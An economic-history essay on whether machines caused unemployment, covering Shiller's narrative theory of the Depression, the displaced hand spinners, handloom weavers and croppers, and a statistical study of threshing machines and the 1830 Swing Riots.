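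Optimists also pointed out that machines had multiplied over the past century without causing permanent mass unemployment. The economist Hans Neisser, whose argument EconoSpeak reproduces, thought this proved very little, because many other things had changed over the same period. He compared the optimists' argument to disputing the law of gravity because few people are falling towards the centre of the earth. He argued that economists must hold the other causes constant to measure the effect of machines.

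### Productivity and jobs in the 1930s

Alexopoulos and Cohen show that output per worker fell sharply in the first years of the 1930s and was still low in 1933, when unemployment reached an estimated 25 per cent. If machines had caused the mass dismissals, output per worker should have risen with unemployment. It was recovering by 1934 and booming by the end of the decade. Unemployment was lower in the later 1930s, when new technology was spreading quickly.

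Figures that the Marxist writer Lewis Corey compiled for manufacturing, coal mining, railways and building fit this timing. Unemployment in these industries averaged 7.6 per cent in the prosperous years 1900 to 1906 and 9.5 per cent in 1927 to 1929, a slow rise that Slichter might have expected. It then jumped to 35.2 per cent in 1930 to 1933. Machines might explain some of the slow rise, but they had not suddenly improved enough to explain the jump.

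Averages can hide losses in particular trades. According to Bix, in the extracts on Econlib, at least 56,000 cigar-making jobs disappeared between 1921 and 1935 because of rolling machines, falling demand and the slump. In car making, by contrast, the president of the car workers' union calculated that productivity rose by 134 per cent between 1923 and 1939 and output by 212 per cent, so employment grew by about 30 per cent. Output had also grown faster than productivity in the nineteenth-century cotton mills.

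Roosevelt's arithmetic was sounder than his conclusion in 1940, when he wrote as if efficiency itself caused the surplus of labour. Productivity in the car industry rose by 17 per cent between 1929 and 1938, so 85 workers in 1938 could make what 100 had made in 1929. An economy with similar gains could return to its old output and still have many people out of work, especially if its population had grown. But this only means that output had to rise well above its 1929 level to employ them.

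The war provided the extra demand. By 1944 the American government was buying on an enormous scale and unemployment was below 2 per cent, even though the machines of the 1930s were still in place and many new ones had been added. Part of the fall came from conscription, which took millions of men out of the civilian labour force, but factories were also short of workers. Bix writes that machines that had seemed a threat in the Depression came to represent a virtue.

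Alexopoulos and Cohen tested the link between new technology and employment more formally. They counted the new technology titles in the Library of Congress for each year from 1909 to 1949, because publishers tend to bring out manuals when a technology reaches the market. Unexpected increases in new titles tended to come before increases in employment, mainly through electrical and automotive technology. Other technologies had little or no effect. The result changed little when they allowed for the unusual years from 1934 to 1939. Their data cover the economy as a whole over only about forty years, so they are weak evidence about any single trade, but they do not support the belief that machines caused the Depression.

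### Did the story make the Depression worse?

Even a mistaken story could have frightened people into spending less, so evidence about productivity cannot settle whether Shiller is right. His best evidence is that talk of technological unemployment was spreading in 1928, more than a year before the crash, so the Depression cannot have started it. But the talk had a basis in fact, because newspapers were reporting falls in factory employment and the first official unemployment figures.

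The timing is also a problem for this view. If Chase's book frightened people in May 1929, the fear did not stop stock prices from rising another 20 per cent, after inflation, over the next five months. In 1933 the *New York Times* did report that fear of Technocracy had led businessmen to delay contracts. By then the economy had been shrinking for more than three years, so this fear could have prolonged the slump but not started it.

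It is also hard to isolate the effect of one story among many. On the Depression, Shiller's 2017 address discusses the crash, the expectation of falling prices, the fear of Communism and alarming news from Europe and Asia, but not machines. In the book he calls the loss of jobs to machines a major popular explanation of the Depression and suggests that the belief itself did damage. Both accounts could be right, since he thinks several stories combined, but he has no measure of how much each one reduced spending.

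The order of events is clearer for the 1950s, because pollsters were by then asking people what they thought. The word "automation" took off in newspapers around 1955. Samuel Lubell, a well-known analyst of public opinion, interviewed people during the recession of spring 1958 and found that few mentioned automation, even as a cause of unemployment. A year later, every third or fourth worker could describe someone a machine had displaced. Shiller suggests that fear of automation may have caused the recessions of 1957–58 and 1960–61. Lubell's interviews make this unlikely for the first, because the fear seems to have become common only after people had lost their jobs. They also show that a word can be popular with journalists for three years before workers take it up.

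Some fears had no visible effect. In a *Fortune* survey in late 1945, 49 per cent of Americans expected a widespread depression within about ten years of the war, and 41 per cent thought the country would probably avoid one. No depression came, which Shiller attributes to more cheerful stories, such as those about the expensive holidays Americans took in 1946. He may be right, but a theory that explains slumps by frightening stories and booms by cheerful ones needs a way to predict which kind will have more influence.

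Experiments can separate cause from effect. Shiller cites studies in advertising, journalism, teaching, health, charity and law in which people who heard a story behaved differently from people who did not. These studies show that stories can influence individual choices, but they are not about machines or jobs. In 2017 he knew of no controlled experiment showing that changing narratives cause economic fluctuations, and he accepted that he could not easily rule out that the economy drives the stories. Researchers could test the view more directly by telling a random half of a group of workers about machines taking jobs like theirs, then comparing how much the two halves save.

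Stories can also affect jobs through policy, even if nobody hoards money. In his 1932 presidential campaign, Roosevelt mocked the idea that the country could always sell whatever its more efficient factories produced. The following year he signed the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which the government tried to keep up wages and prices so that workers could buy more. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argue that the policy delayed recovery by making labour too expensive. Others reply that it may have helped by stopping prices from falling. If Cole and Ohanian are right, a popular belief about machines and overproduction may have helped keep people out of work by encouraging this policy.

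Shiller's own work suggests that unemployment causes much of the spread of this fear. He finds that stories about machines were especially contagious in depressions, and he told Kiplinger in 2019 that full employment was keeping people from being scared of artificial intelligence. In terms of his model, the contagion rate c rises when jobs are scarce. A slump with other causes would then spread the fear, and the fear could deepen the slump by discouraging spending. This weaker version of his claim fits the 1930s better than the idea that the story caused the Depression, but nobody has measured how many jobs were lost because of the fear.

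## What happened to hand spinners, weavers and croppers

Most of the people who lost work to textile machines were not Luddites. In 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, nearly all of them women and children, spun yarn by hand. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820, and Yorkshire had about 3,400 croppers in 1817.

### Spinning at home

A hand spinner turned wool, flax or cotton into yarn on a wheel, usually in her own cottage. A clothier, the merchant who organised the work, supplied the fibre and paid her by the pound for the yarn. She could leave the wheel for the harvest and go back to it in winter, when farms had little work for women.

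The figure of 700,000 spinners comes from *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* by the Cambridge historian Ben Schneider, who calls it conservative. It amounts to 8 per cent of the population, which probably made spinning the largest employment outside farming. Craig Muldrew, whose research drew other historians to the subject, put the number at over a million women and children by 1750. Schneider had earlier calculated between 1.18 and 1.38 million for the 1770s by dividing the supply of fibre by the amount one spinner could process.

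Inventors created the spinning jenny, the water frame and the spinning mule in the 1760s and 1770s. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Machines replaced hand spinning in cotton first, then in wool and flax. In recollections reprinted on a university website as *William Radcliffe on the effects of technological change in the cotton industry*, a cotton manufacturer wrote that before the machines, anyone between seven and eighty who could see and move their hands could earn one to three shillings a week without asking the parish for help. By 1788 all but one of the establishments he knew had put their hand wheels in storage.

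Spinners and their families attacked some of the machines in the 1770s, a generation before the Luddites, and a booklet of 1780 proposed a tax on the machines. The government refused to limit them or to support the people they had put out of work.

### What spinners earned

How much these families lost depends on what the spinners had earned, and historians' estimates differ by a factor of two or more. Allen, whose wage series established the pause in real wages, argues that inventors built spinning machines because British labour was expensive. He put a hand spinner's pay at 8 pence a day in 1750 and 12 pence in the early 1770s. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected over 2,500 observations of spinners' pay, mostly from account books, and found that spinners usually earned 3 or 4 pence a day. The table gives their averages, in pence a day, beside the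 pay for casual day work.

| Decade | Hand spinners | Women's casual work | Men's casual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750s | 3.7 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| 1760s | 3.2 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| 1770s | 4.5 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 1780s | 3.2 | 6.4 | 13.3 |
| 1790s | 3.9 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| 1800s | 3.7 | 8.1 | 19.8 |

Much of the gap comes from output. Historians had long assumed that a woman could spin about a pound of fibre a day. In most of the records that Humphries and Schneider examined, spinners averaged between one and three and a half pounds a week. The cashbook of Thomas Griggs, an Essex clothier, shows one of them, a Widow Watson, bringing in 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759. At the rate he often paid, about 7 pence a pound, she earned little more than a shilling a week.

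Allen replied in *Spinning their wheels* (2018) that these figures are a poor measure of the price of labour, because nobody knows how many hours the spinners worked. He also objected that much of the evidence on output came from schools and charities, which chose people because they were unproductive. He said his own figures were for a full day's work, and that most women spun for the equivalent of only about 100 days a year.

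Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Wages at the Wheel*, answered that workhouses had enforced long days, up to twelve hours in summer in one parish, and that poor women were unlikely to turn down paid work. They cited Thomas Jefferson's measurements of a day's spinning by enslaved women on his plantation, which were about half a pound for cotton and just under a pound for wool. They also pointed out that Allen had dropped the 12 pence from his series, which removed the peak that was supposed to explain the timing of the inventions. Adding 1,726 observations changed their averages little.

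Allen is probably right that the schools and workhouses lower the average. Griggs ran a business, and his spinners averaged 3.4 pounds a week, more than those in the spinning school or the Ely workhouse. But a pound a day would be six pounds a week, and even the best quarter of his spinners managed only about four. The cashbook doesn't record hours, so we can't tell whether Widow Watson spun all day or half of it. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, gives Allen some support. It reports that by the 1780s pay in the eastern counties had fallen to 4 pence a day from 7 or 8 pence forty years before. The account books for East Anglia show no such fall, with averages of 3.9 pence in the 1750s and 3.7 in the 1780s.

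The dispute matters much more for explaining the inventions than for measuring what families lost. On Allen's assumptions, a woman who spun for 100 full days at 8 pence earned 800 pence a year, or £3 6s. 8d. At the average of 3.7 pence, she would have needed about 216 days to earn the same. A labourer who worked 250 days at 11 pence earned about £11 9s. On either account, a wife's spinning brought in a little under a quarter of the couple's combined earnings. Children's spinning could raise the share, and Muldrew thought it often exceeded a third in poor families.

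### Work after the wheel

Schneider compared surveys made over more than sixty years to find out what replaced spinning. The writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women almost everywhere, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 the commissioners investigating the Poor Laws received answers from 1,563 parishes. About 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Seasonal work, which overlaps with the first category, was reported by 19 per cent.

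Schneider also matched the places that appear in both surveys. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning around 1770, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By 1834 none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work.

This is the best evidence that the loss lasted, and it contradicts the optimists' belief that machines left no large group out of work for long. But Britain's population had also nearly doubled since 1770, and farming had been depressed since the end of the war with France. Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor found only a handful of places where women's work was scarce or seasonal, although it covered fewer places than Young's. However, several parishes in 1834 blamed the end of spinning without being asked about it, and complaints had begun much earlier. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial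 revolution* (2023), a longer version of Schneider's research, dates the first effects to the 1780s.

*Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, a pamphlet of about 1794 (reprinted by Fordham University), explained why the women were worse placed than other textile workers. The men and boys who combed the wool might find another trade. A day-labourer's wife in a parish without manufactures had to work at home, and once the spinning work disappeared she could earn money only in the fields. Field work paid more per day than spinning, but there was little of it in winter.

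The effect of spinning machines on hand spinners varied from place to place. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, hand spinners at Kendal complained about the machines at first and then stopped, and at Barnstaple in 1791 the jennies had not noticeably harmed the trade. At Pucklechurch, near Bristol, the machines were driving out the weaker spinners, and the rest had to spin finer thread for the same money.

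The effect of losing hand spinning also varied between families. Cheap machine-made yarn raised the demand for weavers, so a weaver's household might lose the wife's earnings but gain more from the husband's. A farm labourer's household had no such gain. Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, argue that the government tolerated the women's unemployment partly because male weavers were doing well. They also think the loss of this work helped to establish the male-breadwinner family. Spinning disappeared decades before average real wages grew much, which is evidence against some historians' view that wives gave up paid work by choice as their husbands' pay rose. Some women may still have preferred to stay at home when the only alternative was poorly paid, and we cannot tell from a survey of parishes what they wanted.

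Allen disagrees with Humphries and Schneider about spinners' pay but agrees that the spinners lost their work. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) he calls the end of hand spinning the first case of large-scale technological unemployment. He quotes William Cobbett, who in the 1820s partly blamed machinery for the misery of a Cotswold village where women had lost their work spinning wool for the blanket makers of Witney.

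Schneider suggests that historians overlooked the spinners because women's work left fewer records than men's, and because nobody had tried to measure the loss from written descriptions. But *The Industrial Revolution* had already called the loss of spinning work a wider and more serious evil than weavers' distress in earlier centuries.

### Why there were more weavers as their pay fell

Weaving remained a hand trade for about forty years after machines took over cotton spinning. The number of handloom weavers rose quickly because all the new yarn had to be woven into cloth. Allen gives these figures for cotton weaving in Britain.

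| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 |
| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 108,894 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 249,627 | 43,000 |

Allen calculated many of the early numbers from the amount of yarn, assuming that one weaver used 300 pounds a year. They are therefore estimates of the workers needed, and would leave out anyone who was idle or worked half the week.

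No one recorded weavers' pay year by year, so historians have pieced it together from contemporary estimates. Allen checked the estimates by subtracting the cost of yarn and the merchant's expenses from the price of cloth. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage, and by about 1790 he earned roughly the same. From 1793 to 1817 he earned, on average, about a third more. Allen calculates that without this premium a piece of standard printing cloth would have sold for 245 pence instead of 300. A good weaver made just over two pieces a week, so the premium added nearly ten shillings to his weekly pay, bringing it to about 20 shillings.

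By 1820, hand weavers earned a quarter less than factory workers, according to the Stone Center's comparison. A woman in a weaving mill earned about 11 shillings a week in 1818, so a hand weaver earning a quarter less would have made about eight. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three or four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

Allen attributes the collapse in hand weavers' pay to the power loom. Once mills could sell cloth more cheaply, merchants would pay hand weavers only what was left of the lower price after the yarn and other costs. This explanation fits the 1820s and 1830s well but the years before 1820 less well, because power looms then wove at most a tenth of the cloth. The number of hand weavers was still growing, and the simplest explanation for the early fall in pay is that too many people had joined the trade.

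Duncan Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), the standard history of the cotton weavers, emphasises how easy plain weaving was to learn. Many newcomers could enter the trade in good years, and when pay fell they had little reason to leave at once because they already had a loom and a cottage to put it in. Immigration added to the numbers, and *The Industrial Revolution* mentions severe competition from Irish weavers in the west of Scotland. It also mentions that hand wages for some cloth were so low that machinery did not pay. Very low wages therefore helped keep the handloom in use.

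The same thing happened in Ulster, where linen weavers earned about a shilling a day. Manufacturers there could have used power looms with only small changes, but they kept to hand weaving until the Famine of the 1840s killed or drove out much of the workforce and wages rose. Allen uses this to test his main argument that the weavers' good years brought the power loom forward.

William Horrocks's loom of 1802 averaged about 35 passes of the shuttle a minute over the day, compared with about 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who cost less than hand weavers. From 1803 mills could also treat the yarn on a separate dressing machine, which let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms.

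While hand weavers were so well paid, Allen calculates, a power loom with a dressing machine needed only 33 passes a minute to cover its costs. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, it would have needed about 70, which mills reached only around 1820. If Allen is right, the pay that drew people into weaving also helped to end the trade by making power looms profitable sooner. The calculation covers one kind of cloth and assumes a 15 per cent return on capital, but the gap between 33 and 70 is wide enough that some error would not change the conclusion.

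Bythell was less gloomy about that ending than earlier historians. He thought many weavers, especially in the Lancashire towns, found other work fairly quickly. Allen's figures give this some support. The number of hand weavers fell by 128,000, or two-thirds, between 1835 and 1845, which is too many for death alone to explain. Many must have left for other work, but the figures do not show what the work was or what it paid.

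### The croppers' own count

Yorkshire's croppers counted themselves. On 11 February 1817 the House of Commons heard their petition, which Hansard prints, with totals for three dates.

| Date | Out of work | Partly employed | Fully employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1816 | 1,043 | 1,380 | 922 | 3,345 |
| 28 October 1816 | 1,166 | 1,352 | 860 | 3,378 |
| 3 February 1817 | 1,170 | 1,445 | 763 | 3,378 |

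By February 1817, 35 per cent of the croppers had no work and only 23 per cent had full work. Those with some work averaged no more than five to ten shillings a week. The petitioners blamed machinery. They wrote that in 1806 Yorkshire had only five gig mills and at most 100 pairs of machine-driven shears. Thompson's history gives 72 gig mills and 1,462 pairs of shears by 1817.

The croppers compiled these figures to persuade Parliament, and they did their counting during the slump that followed the war with France. The number of men in full work fell by 159 in less than six months, which is probably too fast for new machines alone to explain. There is also no count from before the machines, when some croppers must have been idle in bad years too. Still, the number of machines had grown more than tenfold in eleven years, and if trade had recovered, much of the work would have gone to them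 rather than to hand shears.

### Who got the factory jobs

Factories created jobs, but far fewer than hand spinning had provided. By Schneider's count, the new textile technology directly employed less than 1 per cent of Britain's population in 1851, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. The population was about 21 million, so women and girls held at most about 100,000 of these jobs. Some of the other spinners or their daughters must have found work outside the factories, for instance as servants, but the parish reports of 1834 suggest that many places had too little of it.

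Most of the mills were also far from many of the spinners' homes. Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire had many of the mills, while the spinners had lived all over the country. Griggs alone had about 400 spinners in 22 parishes around his Essex workshop. A young single woman might move to a mill town, but a labourer's wife with small children could hardly do so unless her husband found work there too.

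Children spinning on the wheel produced much less than adults and earned less. Humphries and Schneider think machinery was attractive partly because it narrowed this gap, so that employers could make more use of children. Mechanisation might therefore have benefited a twelve-year-old girl in Lancashire even though it took away her grandmother's living.

Power looms usually moved weaving from men at home to women in mills. Allen's model mill of 1818 had 100 looms and about 50 weavers, most of them women, on about 11 shillings a week. At the power-loom speeds of about 1820, and working six twelve-hour days a week, such a mill could weave as much as about 150 good hand weavers. It also employed winders, warpers and dressers, three mechanics, four warehousemen and a few others. The bookkeeper and the engineer earned 27 shillings each, more than a weaver had made in the best years, but few hand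 weavers can have had the training for either job.

### Whether the displaced recovered

The pay of hand weavers who stayed at their looms fell for a generation. A weaver who started in 1806 at 25 would have been nearly 70 in 1850, when only 43,000 hand weavers were left. Those who left the trade may have done better. The croppers are even harder to follow, because there are no counts after February 1817 to show how many of the 1,170 men without work found any.

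Spinners probably lost the most in total, but the strongest evidence concerns their descendants. A woman who was 30 when cotton spinning moved into the mills in the 1780s would have been about 80 in 1834, so the parishes that reported no work for women that year were mostly describing people who had never earned a living by hand spinning. These women are entrants in the sense used here, and the evidence that they were harmed is good, at least in the farming counties. The evidence of harm to the incumbents consists of pamphlets, local complaints and calculations of lost wages, and nobody has traced a large group of them.

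Tracing individual workers would require records that name the same person before and after the machine arrived. The 1841 census was the first in Britain for which most of the names survive. Researchers could look for its handloom weavers in the 1851 census, much as Feigenbaum and Gross followed telephone operators from one census to the next. That would cover the last years of the trade but not the collapse of the 1820s. For the croppers, baptism registers gave the father's occupation from 1813, so a man with several children might appear first as a cropper and later as something else. The petition may help too, since its identical totals for October and February suggest that the organisers kept a list of names.

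The spinners would be much harder to trace, because clerks seldom recorded a married woman's work. Poor-relief accounts, and the statements people had to make about their past when they claimed relief, could still show what happened to some of them. Comparing parishes that had relied on spinning with similar parishes that had not would also help separate the effect of the machines from that of the farming slump.

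## Whether threshing machines caused the Swing Riots

After 1810, the farming counties that had lost hand spinning in the late eighteenth century began to lose threshing, another kind of winter work. The Swing rioters smashed hundreds of threshing machines, but they also demanded higher wages and drove out the overseers who managed poor relief, so historians disagree about how much the machines contributed to the riots.

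### Threshing by hand and by machine

A labourer threshed by swinging a flail, two sticks joined by a strap, over his head and beating the cut corn until the grain came loose from its husks. Threshing was slow, and it mattered to labourers because it filled the months when farms had little other work. Caprettini and Voth quote a landowner from Canterbury whose parish had 23 barns and no machines. At least fifteen men could find threshing work in those barns until May.

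Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and few farmers bought them until after 1810, when prices fell and the machines improved. To measure the labour they saved, Caprettini and Voth read 38 volumes of county farming surveys. These describe 121 machines, but only 28 in enough detail to calculate output per worker. The 24 horse-driven machines threshed about five times as much wheat per worker as a man with a flail, and the three water-driven ones more than ten times as much. Machines that people turned by hand saved no labour.

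With a machine that raised each worker's output fivefold, three people could do the work of the fifteen men near Canterbury. Horses supplied the power, and women and boys could do much of the rest. The machine displaced the threshers without creating any skilled work for them on the farm. But a farmer who dismissed his threshers might still have to pay part of their keep through the local tax for poor relief.

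### The riots and the punishments

According to Griffin, the first attack on a threshing machine was at Elham in Kent on 24 August 1830. A court gave the first machine breakers only four days in prison, although it could have transported them for seven years, and Griffin thinks the light sentence encouraged others. Farmers began to receive threatening letters signed by an invented "Captain Swing", and by October *The Times* was calling the whole movement "Swing". The riots peaked in late November and were mostly over by the following April.

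*The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021) counts the incidents by type, using a list that a society of local historians compiled from court records and newspapers.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Arson and attempted arson | 1,360 |
| Breaking threshing machines | 538 |
| Riots over wages | 289 |
| Threatening letters | 270 |
| Robbery | 254 |
| Rescuing prisoners and attacking police | 102 |
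| Breaking other machines | 82 |
| Maiming animals | 74 |
| Riots over tithes | 67 |
| Damage to crops, fences and other property | 32 |

Fewer than one incident in five was an attack on a threshing machine. Most rioters were landless labourers hired by the day or week, and about 16 per cent of those arrested were village craftsmen and traders. The rioters asked for higher wages, for more work, and for employers to pay a full wage instead of leaving the parish to top it up. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage. Some crowds probably broke machines to press these demands, as the Nottinghamshire knitters had broken frames.

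Local authorities were slow to act, partly because they relied on volunteers who often sympathised with the rioters. A new government took office in November 1830 and arrested about 2,000 people within a month. The courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 and commuted the rest, mostly to transportation to Australia.

### Riots and machines, parish by parish

If threshing machines caused the riots, parishes with machines should have rioted more than similar parishes without them. Caprettini and Voth tested this across their 9,674 parishes, using the county surveys and newspaper advertisements to count machines. Most of the advertisements offered a farm for sale or rent and listed a threshing machine among its assets, like one for a farm at Ashprington in Devon in 1829. In another, a manufacturer named past customers. These sources show a machine in about 5 per cent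 of parishes.

Between 1830 and 1832, 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded threshing machine had at least one riot, compared with 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine.

Parishes with machines may have differed in other ways that made riots likely, such as having more people. Caprettini and Voth therefore used a regression, which estimates how the number of riots changes with each extra machine among otherwise similar parishes. They controlled for population density, the share of workers in farming, the ratio of men to women, and the distances to Elham and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.39 more riots, or 0.35 when they compared only parishes in the same broad region. The average parish had 0.31 riots, so one more machine was associated with roughly twice as many.

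Caprettini and Voth show in their appendix that only about a quarter of these extra riots were attacks on threshing machines. The rest were fires, wage riots and other protests. This fits the idea that the machines made labourers angrier in general, but it would also fit if the farmers who bought machines were unpopular for other reasons.

The percentages also imply that about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no recorded machine. Either most of the riots had other causes, or the advertisements missed most of the machines. They certainly missed many, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes and only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one.

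### Soil as a stand-in for machines

Some farmers may have avoided machines because they feared trouble, which would make the regression understate the machines' effect. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had "so many hands thrown upon him" that he had his land dug with spades instead of ploughed. Unrecorded factors may also have led to both machines and riots, and the regression cannot control for those.

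Economists get round this problem with an instrumental variable, something that made people adopt a machine but had no other connection with the outcome. Caprettini and Voth used soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, because oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. Britain's heavy clays held water and made wheat harder to grow, so farmers sowed it more often on light soils and had more reason to buy machines there. A modern geological map shows the soil of each parish, which farmers in 1820 could have done little to change.

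The calculation compares a parish whose soil is all heavy with one whose soil is all light, other things being equal. The heavy parish had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then 0.034 of a machine must account for 0.218 of a riot:

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine

| Parishes compared | Ordinary regression | Soil method |
|---|---|---|
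| Anywhere in England and Wales | 0.39 | 6.4 |
| Within the same region | 0.35 | 6.6 |
| Within the same county | 0.32 | 4.4 |

The soil estimates are between 14 and 19 times as large as the ordinary ones. Caprettini and Voth gave three reasons in a draft of September 2019. First, fear of riots kept some farmers from buying machines, which lowers the ordinary estimates. Second, the missing machines also lower them. Third, the soil method measures the effect in parishes that bought machines because they grew a lot of wheat. These parishes needed many labourers at harvest, so a machine would have left more men idle there in winter than elsewhere.

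All three may be true, but 6.4 riots is too high an estimate for a typical machine. The data contain about 600 machines. At 6.4 riots each, they would account for more than 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place.

The missing machines probably explain much of this, because they make the soil estimate too high and the ordinary one too low. Caprettini and Voth do not make the following calculation. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, which is about the rate in the parishes where rioters attacked machines, then the gap of 0.034 recorded machines between parishes with light and heavy soil means the real gap was about 0.31. Dividing 0.218 riots by 0.31 machines gives 0.7 riots per machine.

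The ordinary estimate needs a different correction. If the records include only one machine in nine, then about 45 per cent of the parishes with no recorded machine had one. The comparison therefore shows only 55 per cent of the true effect, and 0.39 divided by 0.55 is also about 0.7. The two methods may not agree this closely in practice, since the share of machines recorded surely varied from place to place and the 320 parishes may not be typical. But gaps in the records could explain the whole difference between the estimates, and a figure below one riot per machine is much easier to believe than six.

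### Whether light soil mattered in other ways

The soil method fails if light soil led to riots by some route other than machines. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with light and heavy soil had similar population density, occupations, spending on poor relief and shares of land under cereals. Soil also had no clear connection with arson or machine breaking before 1830. They calculate that the effect of machines would remain statistically significant unless another route accounted for about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots.

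The evidence from before 1830 is weaker than it looks because unrest was rare. The newspaper search found only 679 incidents in the whole country between 1758 and 1829, an average of less than 0.1 per parish.

A more specific worry is the harvest, which failed in 1829 and was poor again in 1830. Where farmers grew a lot of wheat, a bad harvest meant less grain to thresh and so less winter work, even in parishes with no machines. Light-soil parishes could therefore have suffered more in the winter when the riots broke out, and their earlier calm would not rule this out. The link between machines and riots held up when Caprettini and Voth allowed for unusual rainfall and temperature in 1830, but they did this only in the ordinary regression.

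The claim that threshing machines made riots more likely still seems well supported, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The link appears within counties as well as between them, and in both the soil comparison and the direct one.

### Towns and common land

The effect of a machine depended on what other work a labourer could find. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.17 more riots in the closer half and 0.54 more in the more distant half. They interpret this using the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people with a grievance can either leave ("exit") or protest ("voice"). A labourer near Manchester could look for work in town, but one in Wiltshire had few places to go. Parishes had no duty to support poor people from elsewhere, which made it risky to move even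 a short distance.

Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Norwich is one of the 15 centres and its county, Norfolk, was among the counties with the most riots.

Enclosure made a similar difference. Landowners had been enclosing common land, where many labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. In parishes with more enclosure, each threshing machine was associated with 0.62 more riots, against 0.22 in the others. Families that had lost their grazing depended almost entirely on wages, so losing threshing work would hurt them more. Both comparisons use the ordinary regression, because the soil method is too imprecise in samples half the size. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive.

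### What happened to winter work

The published article gives winter unemployment as 7.6 per cent where threshing machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These cannot be unemployment rates, because a table in the same article shows that unemployment in the parishes with figures averaged 12.8 per cent in winter and 6.7 per cent in summer.

Caprettini and Voth explain the numbers in their online appendix. The gap between winter and summer unemployment averaged 5.5 percentage points across 574 parishes, and it was about two points wider for each recorded machine, which gives roughly 7.6. Machines made no difference to unemployment in summer, when nobody threshed. Their September 2019 draft had described the 5.5 and 7.6 figures correctly.

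In parishes with a recorded threshing machine, about two more of every hundred farm labourers were out of work in winter than the season alone would explain. That is a small difference for a machine that could do the work of many men. But many of the comparison parishes must have had unrecorded machines, which would make the difference look smaller than it was. The survey also asked for labourers "generally out of employment", so a man with two or three days' work a week might not have been counted. The answers date from the early 1830s, after rioters had destroyed several hundred machines.

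### Harvests, poor relief and enclosure

Threshing machines had been spreading for about twenty years before the riots, so they cannot explain why the riots came in 1830. *Captain Swing* (1969), by Hobsbawm and George Rudé, is the best-known history of the riots. It attributes much of the unrest to the machines, but explains the timing by bad weather, a poor harvest and the prospect of another hard winter. News of the revolutions in France and Belgium that summer may have added to the unrest in Kent.

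The timing of the riots' end also suggests that seasonal unemployment was a cause. In spring 1831 farms needed labour again, but by then most parishes had few targets left, and the arrests must have helped end the riots too.

A parliamentary inquiry soon after the riots blamed them mainly on the failings of the Poor Laws. The rioters did complain about poor relief, and in many parishes they forced the overseers out. But Caprettini and Voth could not test this explanation properly, because too few parishes have spending records. They also had too little data to test the historian John Stevenson's view that the rioters were often attacking Irish migrant labourers. Tithes, the share of farm produce that went to the Church, account for only about 2 per cent of the incidents.

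Griffin suggested that men who had returned from the war with France played a part in the riots. Parishes with more men relative to women in 1801 had fewer riots, and Caprettini and Voth read this as support for Griffin, since these parishes had probably sent fewer men to fight. The test is very indirect, because the war went on until 1815 and the riots came fifteen years later.

Some of these causes made the effect of the machines worse. The comparison above suggests that enclosure made labourers more dependent on threshing, and the Poor Laws kept them in the parish where they had lost that work. A labourer who burned a rick in November 1830 may have been angry about all of this, so assigning his fire to a single cause would be artificial.

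### How the riots spread

Many parishes may have rioted simply because their neighbours had. Aidt and colleagues studied 10,335 English parishes over the 40 weeks from late June 1830 to early April 1831, and asked whether a riot within 10 kilometres made a parish more likely to riot the following week. They compared each parish with itself from week to week. Its soil, machines and enclosed fields hardly changed over the period, so these cannot explain why it rioted in one week and not another.

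An average parish had 0.0054 riots a week. One riot nearby raised this by 0.0029, or more than half, in the next week. The average parish had about 34 neighbours within that distance, so each riot led to about 0.1 new riots around it. In the middle weeks, each riot led to about 1.7 more, so the unrest could grow by itself, as a story does in Shiller's model.

Most labourers could not read, and news seems to have travelled mostly by word of mouth. Riots were more likely near a fair in the week after it, especially if there had already been riots close to the fairground. People at a fair in Norwich on 27 November apparently heard that the authorities were making concessions, and two days later riots broke out in several nearby parishes. Being close to a coach stop or a town with a newspaper made no clear difference to the likelihood of riots.

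Arrests discouraged further riots in the same parish but not in neighbouring ones. Riots also spread more easily to parishes that had petitioned Parliament about slavery, electoral reform or Catholic rights. Aidt and colleagues take these petitions as a sign that a parish had people who could organise others.

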